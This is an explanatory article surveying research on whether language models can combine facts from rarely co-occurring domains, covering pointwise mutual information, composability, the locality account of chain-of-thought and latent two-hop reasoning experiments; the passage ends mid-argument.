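# How reliably language models chain facts from domains that are seldom seen together

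## What does it mean to chain facts that are seldom seen together?

Multi-hop reasoning means answering a question by combining two or more separate facts. For example, answering "What is the climate of France's capital?" requires knowing that the capital of France is Paris and that Paris has an oceanic climate. A large language model (a neural network trained on a vast body of writing to predict the next piece of text) may have learned both facts even if very little of its training text connects them. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023), the source of this example, notes that Wikipedia pages about countries usually give the capital and pages about cities usually give the climate, but a country's page seldom describes the climate of its capital.

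Each of the two facts is a single-hop fact, meaning it states one relation between two things. The question starts from France, the head entity. Each fact provides one step, or hop: the first leads from France to Paris, and the second from Paris to the oceanic climate, which is the answer. Paris is the bridge, the entity that both facts contain but the question does not name. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) write this with functions in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*: r₁(France) = Paris and r₂(Paris) = oceanic climate, so r₂(r₁(France)) = oceanic climate. The second relation, r₂, takes the bridge as its input, so it cannot be applied until the bridge has been supplied.

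A question of the same form can combine facts from two fields. An example is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year Naples hosted the G7 summit?" The head entity is Naples, the bridge is 1994 and the answer is George Olah. One fact belongs to diplomacy and the other to the history of chemistry, and only the year connects them. Yang and colleagues included questions of this type in SOCRATES, their test set of 7,232 chained questions.

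Research questions cross fields in less artificial ways. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of designing a new material, which can require analytical chemistry, solid-state physics and a cost estimate. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, notes that harder research questions often need several fields at once, while existing specialised models often cover only one.

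A model can attempt such a question in two ways. In written chaining, often called chain of thought, it states the intermediate steps before its answer, such as "the capital of France is Paris" and "Paris has an oceanic climate." In latent chaining, it answers immediately, and any intermediate step stays inside the network. Prystawski and colleagues attribute the benefit of writing the steps to local structure in the training data, meaning that strongly related things appear together in small, overlapping groups.

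### Three meanings of "seldom seen together"

The phrase can describe entities, kinds of relation or whole fields, and experimenters have tested all of these under similar names.

Facts can count as seldom seen together when the head entity and the answer rarely appear in the same document. A model that has often read the two names together may take a shortcut, producing the right answer from that association without joining the facts. For SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose head entity and answer never share a document in a stand-in corpus of about 4.8 billion documents.

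It can also mean that writers rarely chain the two kinds of relation, whichever entities are involved. A question might ask for the national anthem of the country where a small university stands. The university and the anthem's title may never have appeared in the same text, but writers often go from a place to its country, and from the country to its anthem, currency or capital. They rarely go from a person's birth year to the leader who hosted that year's G7 summit. SOCRATES includes both kinds of question, and both passed the same document filter. Yang and colleagues suspect that models have learned facts about countries together or in combination more often than facts about years, and a filter on shared documents cannot rule that out.

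Experimenters who write their own training text have finer control, because they can vary compositional exposure for one person or fact at a time. Compositional exposure is whether a fact or entity appears in training examples that chain it with another. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, gave each of them attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and linked them as friends and enemies. The training text contained a biography of everyone, but only one group also appeared in sentences that chained two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. For the other group, the training text included the facts and the same kinds of relations, but never used those particular facts in a chain.

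The third meaning is that the two fields are rarely discussed together. Most people have this meaning in mind when they worry about a model that connects, say, soil chemistry with contract law. It is also the hardest to define. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers on how language systems handle new data and noted that "domain" has no precise definition. The word covers topics, genres and levels of formality.

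A test can therefore cross fields without including any that are far apart. Gong and colleagues worked with 20 scientific domains and built their two-domain sessions from 24 of the 190 possible pairs. They wanted realistic interdisciplinary work, so they averaged the numerical representations of each domain's questions and combined domains that were nearest neighbours. That aim is sensible, but neighbouring fields are probably the ones that authors already discuss together.

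*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,116 laboratory questions with a total of 2,895 sub-field labels, about 2.6 per question. It maps which labels occur together in the questions, but doesn't count how often fields such as polymer chemistry and genetics appear in the same training document. The answers also depend on spectra, gel images and other evidence supplied with the questions, so a model may fail because it misread an image rather than because it couldn't combine two remembered facts.

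Two facts can fit one of the three meanings without fitting the others. Explosives chemistry and peace diplomacy are distant fields, yet dynamite and the Nobel Peace Prize appear together in many documents because almost any short biography of Alfred Nobel mentions both. Two obscure beetles, by contrast, can belong to the same narrow branch of entomology and never appear on the same page. A good score on questions filtered to exclude facts that share documents is therefore weak evidence of how well a model chains facts from distant fields, and a poor score on a cross-field test does not show that the model failed because the facts seldom appear together.

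### Measuring how rarely two things meet

A raw count of shared documents is a poor guide when one of the two things is itself rare. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the observed rate of joint appearance with the rate that chance would give:

PMI(A, B) = log₂ [ p(A, B) / ( p(A) × p(B) ) ]

Here p(A) is the share of documents that contain A, p(B) is the share that contain B, and p(A, B) is the share that contain both. If A and B were independent, the joint share would equal the product of the separate shares, so the fraction would be 1 and its logarithm 0. The logarithm is positive when A and B appear together more often than chance predicts and negative when they appear together less often. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, introduced the measure to the study of word association, taking the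 formula from Robert Fano's work on information theory. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, apply it to the captions used to train image-and-text models, because the words in a rare pair are often rare themselves and a raw count doesn't separate the rarity of the pair from the rarity of its words.

If A appears in 10,000 of one million documents and B appears in 5,000, then p(A) is 0.01, p(B) is 0.005 and their product is 0.00005, so chance predicts 50 documents with both. If 5 documents contain both, the fraction is 5/50, or 0.1, and log₂(0.1) is about −3.3. A and B then share a document a tenth as often as they would if they occurred independently.

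Two more pairs from the same imaginary collection show what the number can and cannot tell.

| Documents with A | Documents with B | Joint documents by chance | Joint documents found | PMI (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 5 | −3.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0001 | 5 | +15.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.005 | 0 | no finite value |

The two common things and the two rare things each appear together in five documents, but the common pair's PMI is at the low end of the scale and the rare pair's is at the high end. So "seldom" can mean either that two things share few documents or that they share fewer than chance predicts. Yang and colleagues filter by whether any document contains both things, whereas Qu and Xie sort pairs by PMI, so their results are not directly comparable.

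In the last row, a hundred documents mention one thing, fifty mention the other, and none mentions both, which is just what chance would produce. Church and Hanks warned in 1990 that PMI values far below zero are hard to establish unless chance predicts a good number of joint appearances. They set aside every pair with five or fewer joint appearances because the measure becomes unstable there. The pair with a PMI of −3.3 has exactly five, but because chance predicts 50, the shortfall is hardly in doubt. For specialised entities, such as a minor protein and a little-known alloy, an analyst will usually be unable to tell whether writers keep the two apart or just rarely write about either.

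The span of text within which A and B count as appearing together also matters. Church and Hanks counted words within five words of each other, Qu and Xie count within a caption, and Yang and colleagues count within a document. In principle, A and B could also be kinds of relation or whole fields. But counting chained relations requires recognising a chain in running text, which is much harder than spotting two names.

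### Why training text cannot cover every combination

Even a large collection is unlikely to contain every pair of concepts, so some facts will still need to be chained. The number of pairs among n concepts is n(n − 1)/2, so 10,000 concepts form 49,995,000 pairs, and they form about 167 billion triples. Qu and Xie work with 21,718 words, which form about 236 million pairs.

These figures prove less than they seem to. A document that mentions 200 of the 10,000 concepts contains 19,900 pairs, so about 2,500 documents could cover all the pairs if no pair appeared twice. But real documents repeat many of the same pairs because, as Prystawski and colleagues observe, a document is usually about a few closely connected topics. A new page on French cities mostly repeats pairs that the previous thousand pages already contained. More text of the same kind therefore adds many examples of the common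 pairs and very few of the missing ones.

There are also far more than 10,000 things worth naming once people, compounds, genes and towns are included, and a million entities make roughly 500 billion pairs. Even when a document mentions both members of a pair, it may not state how they are connected. For most distant combinations, then, a model can only get the answer right by working it out.

### Knowing the parts and joining them

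A model may answer a chained question wrongly because it lacks one of the facts, or because it has both and fails to combine them. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers who want to study how models combine facts use composability, the share of chained questions a model answers correctly among those whose single-hop facts it knows. Here, a model "knows" a fact if it answers correctly when asked for that fact separately.

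Suppose two models are each tested on 1,000 chained questions (the numbers are invented). The smaller model can recall both facts for 400 questions and combines them correctly in 300. It also gets 50 of the other 600 right by luck, so its accuracy is 35% and its composability is 75% (300 of 400). The larger model can recall both facts for 900 questions, combines them correctly in 450 and gets none of the others right. Its accuracy is higher, at 45%, but its composability is 50% (450 of 900). The larger model can recall more facts but combines them less reliably, and only composability measures that reliability.

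Lucky answers can also inflate measured composability, so Yang and colleagues ask each question again with the head entity removed. If the model still names the United States when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year an unspecified person was born, they drop that case, because its correct answer to the full question doesn't show that it chained the facts. When they compare models, they count only questions whose parts every model answers correctly, so that all the models are scored on the same questions.

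A language model can recall single facts well and still fail to chain them, so testing only the single facts can miss the failure. Karmim and colleagues trained small models (124 to 774 million parameters) on their invented biographies. In one condition, the models answered 97% of single-hop questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-hop questions when they had to answer immediately.

Far larger models that write out their work show a milder problem. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) split instructors' solutions to science and engineering problems into steps. Frontier models could often answer the intermediate sub-questions, but had trouble deriving and maintaining correct intermediate results over a whole solution. Those problems involve calculation as well as recall, so the finding is related to the two-hop result but not equivalent to it.

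Composability is measured only on questions whose individual facts the model gets right, and models tend to get right the facts that training text repeats. The measure is therefore likely to be biased toward well-documented subjects, and a high score may not carry over to obscure ones. Composability also differs from the accuracy a user will see. If a model gets each of two facts right 90% of the time and composability is 75%, then roughly 61% of its answers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.75) will come from a correct chain, assuming that the gaps in its knowledge are independent.

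### What counts as a new combination

Chaining facts is one case of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then tested on "Who produced Inception?". The test question combines familiar words and patterns in a new way. The researchers aim to make the combinations differ as much as possible between training and test while keeping the parts about equally common in both, because a failure might otherwise only reflect an unfamiliar part.

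Out-of-distribution testing is the broader practice of testing a model on data that differs systematically from its training data. An out-of-distribution combination joins known parts that rarely or never appear together in the training data. What counts as out of distribution therefore depends on what the experimenters held back. In the chained-relation experiment of *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), every fact about every invented person stays in the training text, but the worked multi-hop examples leave out some pairings of a person with a relation. A test question counts as out of distribution if it needs at least one of those pairings. The training data contains the fact behind each withheld pairing and many worked chains, but no chain that uses that fact. This gap in compositional exposure can exist whether or not the facts come from distant fields.

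With commercial models, nobody outside the developer can check even this much, because the training data is not public. Hupkes and colleagues noted in 2022 that this makes it hard to tell whether a supposedly new test item is new. An outside tester has to estimate novelty from public collections of text, as Yang and colleagues do with 4.8 billion documents, but the model may have been trained on text those collections lack.

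## Why can written steps connect things that training never showed together?

Writing out intermediate steps can improve a model's answer even though it gives the model no new information about the world. A model that writes "the capital of France is Paris" already had what it needed to produce that sentence in its network. The locality hypothesis of Prystawski and colleagues attributes the improvement to the local structure of the training text. A model can estimate the relation between two things directly if it has often read about them together, but it has little evidence to use if it hasn't. When the model writes "Paris", it replaces a question for which it has almost no direct evidence with two questions that its training covered well.

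Written steps can connect local groups only if the groups overlap. The members of each group must be strongly related too, or the model learns nothing useful from reading about them together. The hypothesis also implies that written steps should add little when the training data already presents everything together.

### How a bridge makes up for missing data

Capitals and climates are settled facts, but many relations are only tendencies, so the argument uses probabilities. Let A be what the question gives, C what it asks for and B the bridge. P(C|A) is the probability of C given A. A model that has rarely seen A with C can still estimate this probability by going through B:

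P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) × P(B|A)

The symbol Σ_B means adding up the product for every value that B might take. In the French example, Paris has all the probability, so the sum reduces to the climate prediction for Paris. A model that gave Paris 80% and Lyon 20% would mix the predictions for the two cities in those proportions.

The formula holds only if B separates A from C, meaning that once B is known, learning A does not change the probability of C. The Paris example meets this condition because the city's climate is the same whether or not it is a capital. If A also affects C by another route, the formula needs P(C|A, B) instead of P(C|B). Estimating that directly requires examples that contain all three, which the training data lacks.

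### The reasoning gap

Prystawski and colleagues prove that chaining beats direct prediction in a simple case. The variables form a line, and each depends only on the one before it. Every training example contains two neighbours and never any other pair. The learner settles on the distribution q that minimises

R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

Here p is the distribution of the training data, and u is the uniform distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. H is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as q gives less probability to the outcomes that the other distribution produces. Reducing H(p, q) brings the learner closer to the data, while reducing H(u, q) brings it closer to an even guess, much as smoothing keeps a real learner from becoming overconfident.

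The q that minimises a sum of two such penalties is a weighted average of the two distributions. For neighbouring variables, the learner therefore predicts a mixture of the true probabilities and a uniform distribution. For two variables that never appear in the same example, only the penalty for departing from the uniform distribution remains, so direct prediction gives every possible value the same probability.

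Suppose that A, B and C can each be 0 or 1, that B matches A 90% of the time, and that C matches B 90% of the time. When A is 1, C can be 1 either because both links hold or because both fail:

P(C=1|A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Direct prediction gives 0.5, which is wrong by 0.32. Now suppose the learner's version of each link is 90% truth and 10% even guess. Where the true probability is 0.9, it has learned 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, and where the true probability is 0.1, it has learned 0.14. Chaining these imperfect links gives

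0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.759

which is wrong by only about 0.06. The theorem gives the same result in a more general form. The chained estimate is 81% truth (0.9 × 0.9) and 19% even guess, so its error is 19% of the direct error. The theorem compares squared errors, and there the ratio is 0.19², or about 3.6%. This difference between direct and chained estimates is the reasoning gap.

Each extra link multiplies the share of truth by another 0.9, so the advantage shrinks as the chain grows.

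| Links between the two variables | True probability | Direct prediction | Chained estimate | Share of the direct error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.5 | 0.759 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.5 | 0.687 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.5 | 0.597 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.5 | 0.519 | 35% |

In absolute terms the advantage falls even faster, from 0.26 with two links to 0.02 with ten, because the true relation between A and C also weakens. After ten noisy links, knowing A hardly helps predict C, so even a perfect reasoner would gain little. If the links were certain, the true probability would stay at 1 however long the chain was. A learner with the same 90% grasp of each link would then reach 0.905 after two links and 0.674 after ten, compared with 0.5 for direct prediction.

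The theorem covers pairs that never appear together, whereas most pairs of interest are merely rare. *The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) restates it with an adjustable amount of smoothing and interprets "local" as how densely the training data covers a combination. On that reading, the gap is a matter of degree. In the example, the estimate for a link is 90% truth when the data outweighs the smoothing nine to one. If A and C appeared together one-twentieth as often as the linked pairs, the direct estimate would be about 31% truth, or 0.60, still well short of the 0.759 from chaining. Direct prediction would match chaining once A and C appeared together a little under half as often as the linked pairs.

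The proof also requires the links to be balanced (double stochasticity). For each value of C, its probabilities given the different values of B must add up to 1, as 0.9 and 0.1 do here, and the same must hold between A and B. An even guess about B then leads to an even guess about C. Without this condition, direct prediction can be more accurate by chance. Suppose that P(B=1|A=1) is 1/3, and that C is 1 with probability 0.9 when B is 1 and 0.3 when B is 0. The true answer is exactly 0.5, so the even guess is correct, while chaining the 90% links gives 0.509. Prystawski and colleagues note that they could relax the condition if learners defaulted to overall frequencies instead of an even guess, which is closer to what their trained models did.

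### Training models on invented worlds

The researchers invented the worlds that their models learned about so that they could control which things appeared together. Each world was a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence others. A net had 100 variables, each with a value of 0 or 1, and 100 random arrows between them. A table gave each variable's probability of being 1 for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. The researchers drew these probabilities from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so that linked variables usually influenced each other strongly.

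The experiment used 10 nets chosen from 100 that were generated. In each net, 25 pairs of variables were withheld, so the two variables in a pair never appeared in the same training example. They were not neighbours, but each still carried a lot of information about the other.

Each training example was a short list of variables and their values, such as "X42=1". The researchers' program built each example by picking a central variable at random, taking every variable within a randomly chosen distance of it, and then dropping each variable with 20% probability. The example began with the name of its last variable, so the model learned to write towards a target. For each net, the researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model of about 33 million parameters from scratch on a million examples.

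They then compared four ways of getting a probability for one withheld variable given the other:

- In direct prediction, the model gave the probability at once.
- In scaffolded generation, the researchers supplied the names of intermediate variables that separate the pair, in order, and the model filled in their values.
- In free generation, the model chose the intermediate variables itself and kept going until it reached the target.
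- In negative scaffolded generation, the researchers supplied the same number of irrelevant variables.

Each pair yielded four questions, one for each direction and each given value, which made 1,000 test probabilities across the 10 nets.

With locally structured training data, the model's estimates were significantly closer to the true probabilities when it wrote intermediate steps than when it predicted the answer directly. It did about as well when it chose which variables to use in those steps (free generation) as when it was told which to use (scaffolded generation). Irrelevant steps did not help, so the benefit can't come merely from writing more text before the answer.

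These results depend on averaging. The researchers averaged 10 runs for each estimate that used steps. With only one or two runs, the estimates were worse than direct prediction, and they beat it only with more than three. A single run uses one value for each intermediate variable, and that value may be unlikely. Someone who reads a single chain of thought has only one run, though this matters less when the intermediate variable has only one plausible value, as the capital of France does.

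Two control conditions show that the structure of the data mattered. In one, every training example contained nearly all the variables, except that the withheld pairs still never appeared together. Free generation then did not substantially outperform direct prediction. In the other, the values came from one net and the grouping from a different one. The training examples still contained small, overlapping groups of variables, but the variables in a group often had little influence on each other, and written steps gave no useful advantage. So for written steps to help connect two topics, the text has to show each topic with a shared neighbour that is actually related to both.

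The researchers also found that the variables a model chose in free generation separated the given variable from the target in 70% of traces from models trained on the right local groups, and in 34% of traces from models trained on the wrong ones. The figure was 69% for models that had seen nearly everything together, probably because they listed so many variables that the right ones were usually among them. Local data may therefore help a model pick relevant steps as well as learn the links. But the 30% of traces that failed to separate the pair barely reduced accuracy, since free and scaffolded generation were almost equally accurate.

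Local training also needed less data. A model trained on examples containing all the variables, which could learn the test pairs directly, needed about 650 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to match what free generation achieved after about 200 million tokens of local data. With more training, direct prediction could overtake free generation. Free generation also offsets some of the saving in training by using more computation to answer each question, because it has to write out its steps several times.

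### Falling back on the base rate

Prystawski and colleagues also examined the models' wrong probability estimates. They suspected that a model would give the base rate, which is how often the answer occurs overall, regardless of the question. If C is 1 in 20% of all cases, such a model answers 0.2 whether A is 0 or 1. Similarly, a model asked about the climate of a country's capital might name the most common climate among capital cities, whatever the country.

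When the models trained on the wrong local groups answered directly about withheld pairs, they came close to giving the base rate. Their answers were typically about 0.15 to 0.17 away from it (a mean squared distance of 0.022 or 0.029, depending on the method for choosing group sizes). For the models trained on the right groups, the typical distance was about 0.34 (a mean squared distance of about 0.115).

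When variables hardly influence each other, their values appear together about as often as their separate frequencies predict, so a model trained on them has little to learn beyond those frequencies. Written steps can't fix this, however many the model writes. If the model estimates P(B|A) as P(B) and P(C|B) as P(C), the chaining formula becomes Σ_B P(C) × P(B), which equals P(C), the base rate of C. This failure can be hard to spot in ordinary use because a common answer sounds plausible and is often correct.

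The theorem doesn't explain the base rates, since its learner falls back on an even guess, and the researchers give no reason for the difference. Their figures also suggest that the theorem understates how well direct prediction can work. Models trained on the right groups gave direct answers about withheld pairs that were well away from the base rate, so they had probably learned part of the relation without seeing the two variables together. Dropping variables at random may have helped by exposing the models to many different subsets.

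### How far the invented worlds resemble real text

The Bayes nets are a favourable setting for chaining because each variable has one name and two possible values, whereas real text describes the same thing in many ways and often connects particular cases through abstract principles. The researchers also chose nets and pairs with strong dependencies, because with weak ones the true probability would be close to the base rate and a model could score well without learning any relation. The experiment therefore shows that a reasoning gap can arise, but not how large it is across ordinary questions.

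A path through other variables also connected every withheld pair, because two variables in a Bayes net can carry information about each other only if some path connects them. Two distant fields may have no such path in a model's training text, or only one through a document so obscure that the model learned little from it, and chaining does not help in either case. The findings also apply best to steps that a model writes without worked examples in its prompt.

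Evidence from real reasoning text comes from Just and colleagues, who studied how a smaller "student" model learns from solutions written by larger "teacher" models. They converted solutions to competition maths problems into numerical representations and looked for the closest match in the training data. Single steps had an average similarity of 0.935 to their closest matches, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while whole solutions averaged 0.760. The locality hypothesis would predict this difference, since the solutions combine familiar steps in new ways. However, the comparison is somewhat uneven because each solution contains many steps, so the training data has far more steps than solutions to match against.

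Their training experiment is more persuasive. For each problem, they chose one of several correct solutions to train a 32-billion-parameter student on. When they chose the solution whose individual steps the student found most probable, given only a few preceding steps, the student averaged 72.6% on seven maths benchmarks. When they chose by the probability of the whole solution, it averaged 63.2%, slightly below the 65.1% from choosing at random. Maths may suit this method unusually well, because the same algebraic moves recur in many problems. A step from soil chemistry to contract law is much less likely to recur. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) proposes a broader hypothesis, that written reasoning as a whole is a pattern learned from training data and depends on how closely the test resembles that data.

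### Links between fields may be the hard part

In the Bayes-net experiment, the models usually found a suitable bridge by themselves. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) treats finding the bridge as the difficult part. It represents reasoning as movement between statements, with easy steps within dense clusters and a few improbable steps from one cluster to another. If a cluster roughly corresponds to a field, a model could reason fluently within each of two fields and still seldom write the sentence that links them. The theory assumes that every cluster has at least one link to another, so it doesn't cover fields with no connection.

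Crossing fields can also mean that each step requires a different kind of knowledge. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) analyses a model that has to work out a rule from n examples in its prompt. With written steps, each example shows every step in between, not just the start and the end. If all T steps follow the same rule, each example provides T observations of that rule, and for long chains the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. If every step follows a different rule, the model can't pool the observations and this saving disappears.

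Written steps can still help in that case, because a single step often has a larger margin than the whole chain. The margin is the gap in probability between the best answer and the runner-up, and the number of examples needed grows with its inverse square. In the earlier example, each link has a margin of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the two-link relation from A to C has a margin of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. On margins alone, learning the two-link relation directly would take about 1.6 times as many examples as learning one link.

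Wang and colleagues tested this on questions of the form "the X-th largest city in the Y-th largest state" in the United States. In some questions, both rankings used the same measure, either population or area, and in others, one used population and the other used area. Written steps helped with both kinds of question, but they helped more when the measure was the same. Population and area are not distant fields, so the result is at most weak evidence about what happens when one step requires chemistry and the next requires law. It also concerns rules that the model picks up from its prompt, whereas the locality hypothesis is about facts learned in training.

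### When a small error grows

In the reasoning-gap theorem, imperfect links can weaken the chained estimate but never make it worse than an even guess. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, allow for worse outcomes by dividing a chain's error into two parts. One part is the error the model would still make on the last question if every earlier step had been correct. It is small when the steps lead to a question like those in the training data, which fits the locality hypothesis. For example, a model can break 7 × 26 down into 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. A model trained only on such elementary calculations could then solve a type of problem it had never seen.

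The other part arises because the model's mistakes lead it to a different last question. Its size depends on how much a small change in a question alters the model's answer, and how much a small change in earlier questions and answers alters the next question. In the simplest case, only the product of these two sensitivities matters. Over 10 steps, an error can grow by a factor of at most about 2 if the product is 0.5, 9 if it is 1, and 511 if it is 2. Zhang and colleagues also prove that without limits on these sensitivities, a chain can end in an arbitrarily large error even if the model answers each individual question almost correctly.

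Chains of facts can easily break those limits, because a nearly correct bridge is often useless. In the question about the Naples summit and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, a model that writes 1995 instead of 1994 will name the wrong laureate, even though it is only one year off. Knowing the bridge well can therefore matter more than making close guesses.

### Whether the order of the steps matters

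The locality account can suggest that a model moves from one fact to the next. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested which features of a finished chain help a model to answer. They had models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families write out their reasoning on multiple-choice questions, altered the text, and gave it to a model that had to choose the final answer. In one set of 1,500 questions, accuracy was 49.9% without any reasoning and 84.2% with the original text. Putting the sentences in random order lowered accuracy only to 83.5%. Shuffling every word lowered it to 69.6%, but when words were kept together in groups of three, it was 78.3%.

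Removing sentences that announced the answer made little or no difference, so the model was not simply copying a stated conclusion. Text on the right subject was not enough either, since Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topics gave almost no benefit.

The shuffling results are less damaging to the locality hypothesis than they may appear. Wang and Wei altered the reasoning only after a model had written it in the normal order, so that model had already found the bridge. The Bayes-net models had trained on variables in random order, and a value that separates A from C is informative wherever it appears in the text. The shuffling does undermine the idea that a model must follow a written argument from beginning to end to benefit from it. A correct answer after a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on the logical order of the steps.

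## Can a model join separately learned facts without writing the steps?

A model that has written "Paris" can read the word back and look up the city's climate separately. If it has to answer at once, it must do both lookups in a single pass through its network. Most large language models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers. Each word, or piece of a word, enters the bottom layer as a list of numbers. Every layer revises these lists and passes them up, and the top layer's result determines the next word. Information can't move back down during a pass, so the model has to identify Paris in one layer and its oceanic climate in a higher one.

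Where a network stores a fact therefore matters. If the layers that hold "the capital of France is Paris" come after those that hold "Paris has an oceanic climate", the model finds the bridge, Paris, too late to look up its climate. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, any two would be in the right order about half the time. If order were the only obstacle, accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if the network stores some facts more than once. In their main experiment, accuracy was no better than chance.

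### Invented couples and their birthplaces

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which means they trained the models further on a small set of examples after their general training (pretraining). The examples covered 693 invented triplets, each made up of a person, the person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. Because the people and places were fictional, the models could not have learned the answers in pretraining.

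For 450 of the triplets, the training examples included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once immediately. The researchers included the two-hop answers to teach the general skill of joining facts. For the other 243 triplets, the examples included only the two single facts, in separate documents. Each question came in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 question-and-answer pairs. The researchers then asked the model the two-hop questions about the 243 triplets.

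All four models recalled the single facts well and could answer the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. Loss can show partial success that accuracy misses, such as when a model ranks the right city second. But throughout training, the loss on the correct answers was almost the same as the loss on answers shuffled at random among the questions, so the models gave the right city about as much probability as the answer to another question.

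The researchers then tried to fix the failure in Llama 3 8B by storing the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained only the lower layers on who was married to whom and only higher layers on where the spouses were born. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance level, so storage order was probably not the main obstacle.

In another attempt, they added a penalty that trained a middle layer to represent the spouse whenever a question described one. The model learned to do this for its training questions, but not reliably for the new couples in the test questions, so the result doesn't show whether representing the spouse would have been enough to answer them.

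### When joining succeeded

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document. Adding a sentence or two about the couple's heights and love of climbing made little difference. Inserting facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and inserting facts about ten lowered it to chance, although the loss still showed some learning.

It's debatable whether this counts as joining facts. As Balesni and colleagues suggest, a model that sees Russ and Showing in the same document can learn to predict one from the other without using Hay. The result is therefore good evidence that co-occurrence helps, but rather weak evidence of latent chaining. The model also beat chance when the researchers put the facts in the prompt among ten other triplets, but that test didn't require it to retrieve them from memory.

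A further experiment is more informative because it combined one new fact with one the model had learned in pretraining. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. The model could already know that Martin Odersky created Scala. They built 17 such sets of facts and asked 63 kinds of two-hop question about them. The model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the older facts about 65% of the time. Without writing any steps, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

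No earlier text could have connected Nadia with Odersky, so a remembered association can't explain those answers. Guessing common answers can't explain them either, because the model's loss was much lower on the real answers than on shuffled ones, which include the same common answers. Dividing 20% by 65% suggests a composability of roughly 30%, although results varied a lot between kinds of question. This is far from reliable, but it shows that an ordinary language model can sometimes chain facts internally.

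Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can join two separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining. Their experiment supports this only when the new fact is the first hop and the pretrained fact is the second, because every set used that order. They did not, for example, teach the model a new fact about Scala and then ask for it through a real person whose connection with Scala the model already knew. Experiments on smaller models, described below, give good reason to expect the reverse order to be harder.

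The researchers couldn't explain why one older fact made such a difference. Their best guess was that the failures occur because a model learns Hay separately as the answer to a question about Russ and as the subject of a question about birthplaces. The numbers that make the network output "Hay" may not be the ones it needs to look up Hay's birthplace. Writing out the steps avoids this problem because "Hay" goes back into the network as an ordinary word.

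### Adding chained sentences to the training text

Fine-tuning might be a poor way to teach facts, so it helps to test models that learn everything from scratch. Karmim and colleagues did this with their 100,000 invented people. They split the people into two groups of 50,000, gave only one group compositional exposure, and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own group. They compared nine kinds of added text, and for most kinds, chained sentences made up 70% of each training batch.

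Only some of the chained sentences named the bridge. One might read "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", while another added that the friend was Delia Crane. Some versions were in ordinary English and others were lists of labelled facts. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the exposed group, then tested them on the remaining quarter and on the people without compositional exposure.

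| Added text | Single facts, exposed people | Two-hop, exposed people | Single facts, other people | Two-hop, other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| English, bridge left out | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| English, bridge named | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Labelled facts, bridge left out | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| English and labelled facts, both versions | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |

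The best mixture raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for exposed people but did not improve it for unexposed people. A model of similar size and a design similar to Llama 3 gave almost the same result, with 78% for exposed people and 1% for unexposed people. Forgotten facts must account for some of the failures in the runs where single-fact accuracy for unexposed people fell to around 40%. In the last row, though, the model still knew 82% of the facts about unexposed people but answered hardly any of the questions that combined them.

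Karmim and colleagues conclude that compositional exposure is necessary for latent chaining. Based on their own data, I would be wary of that conclusion if "chaining" means a general skill.

The added sentences seem to state the answers to the test questions. A model trained on "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can output "Ashford" from memorization, without identifying the friend.

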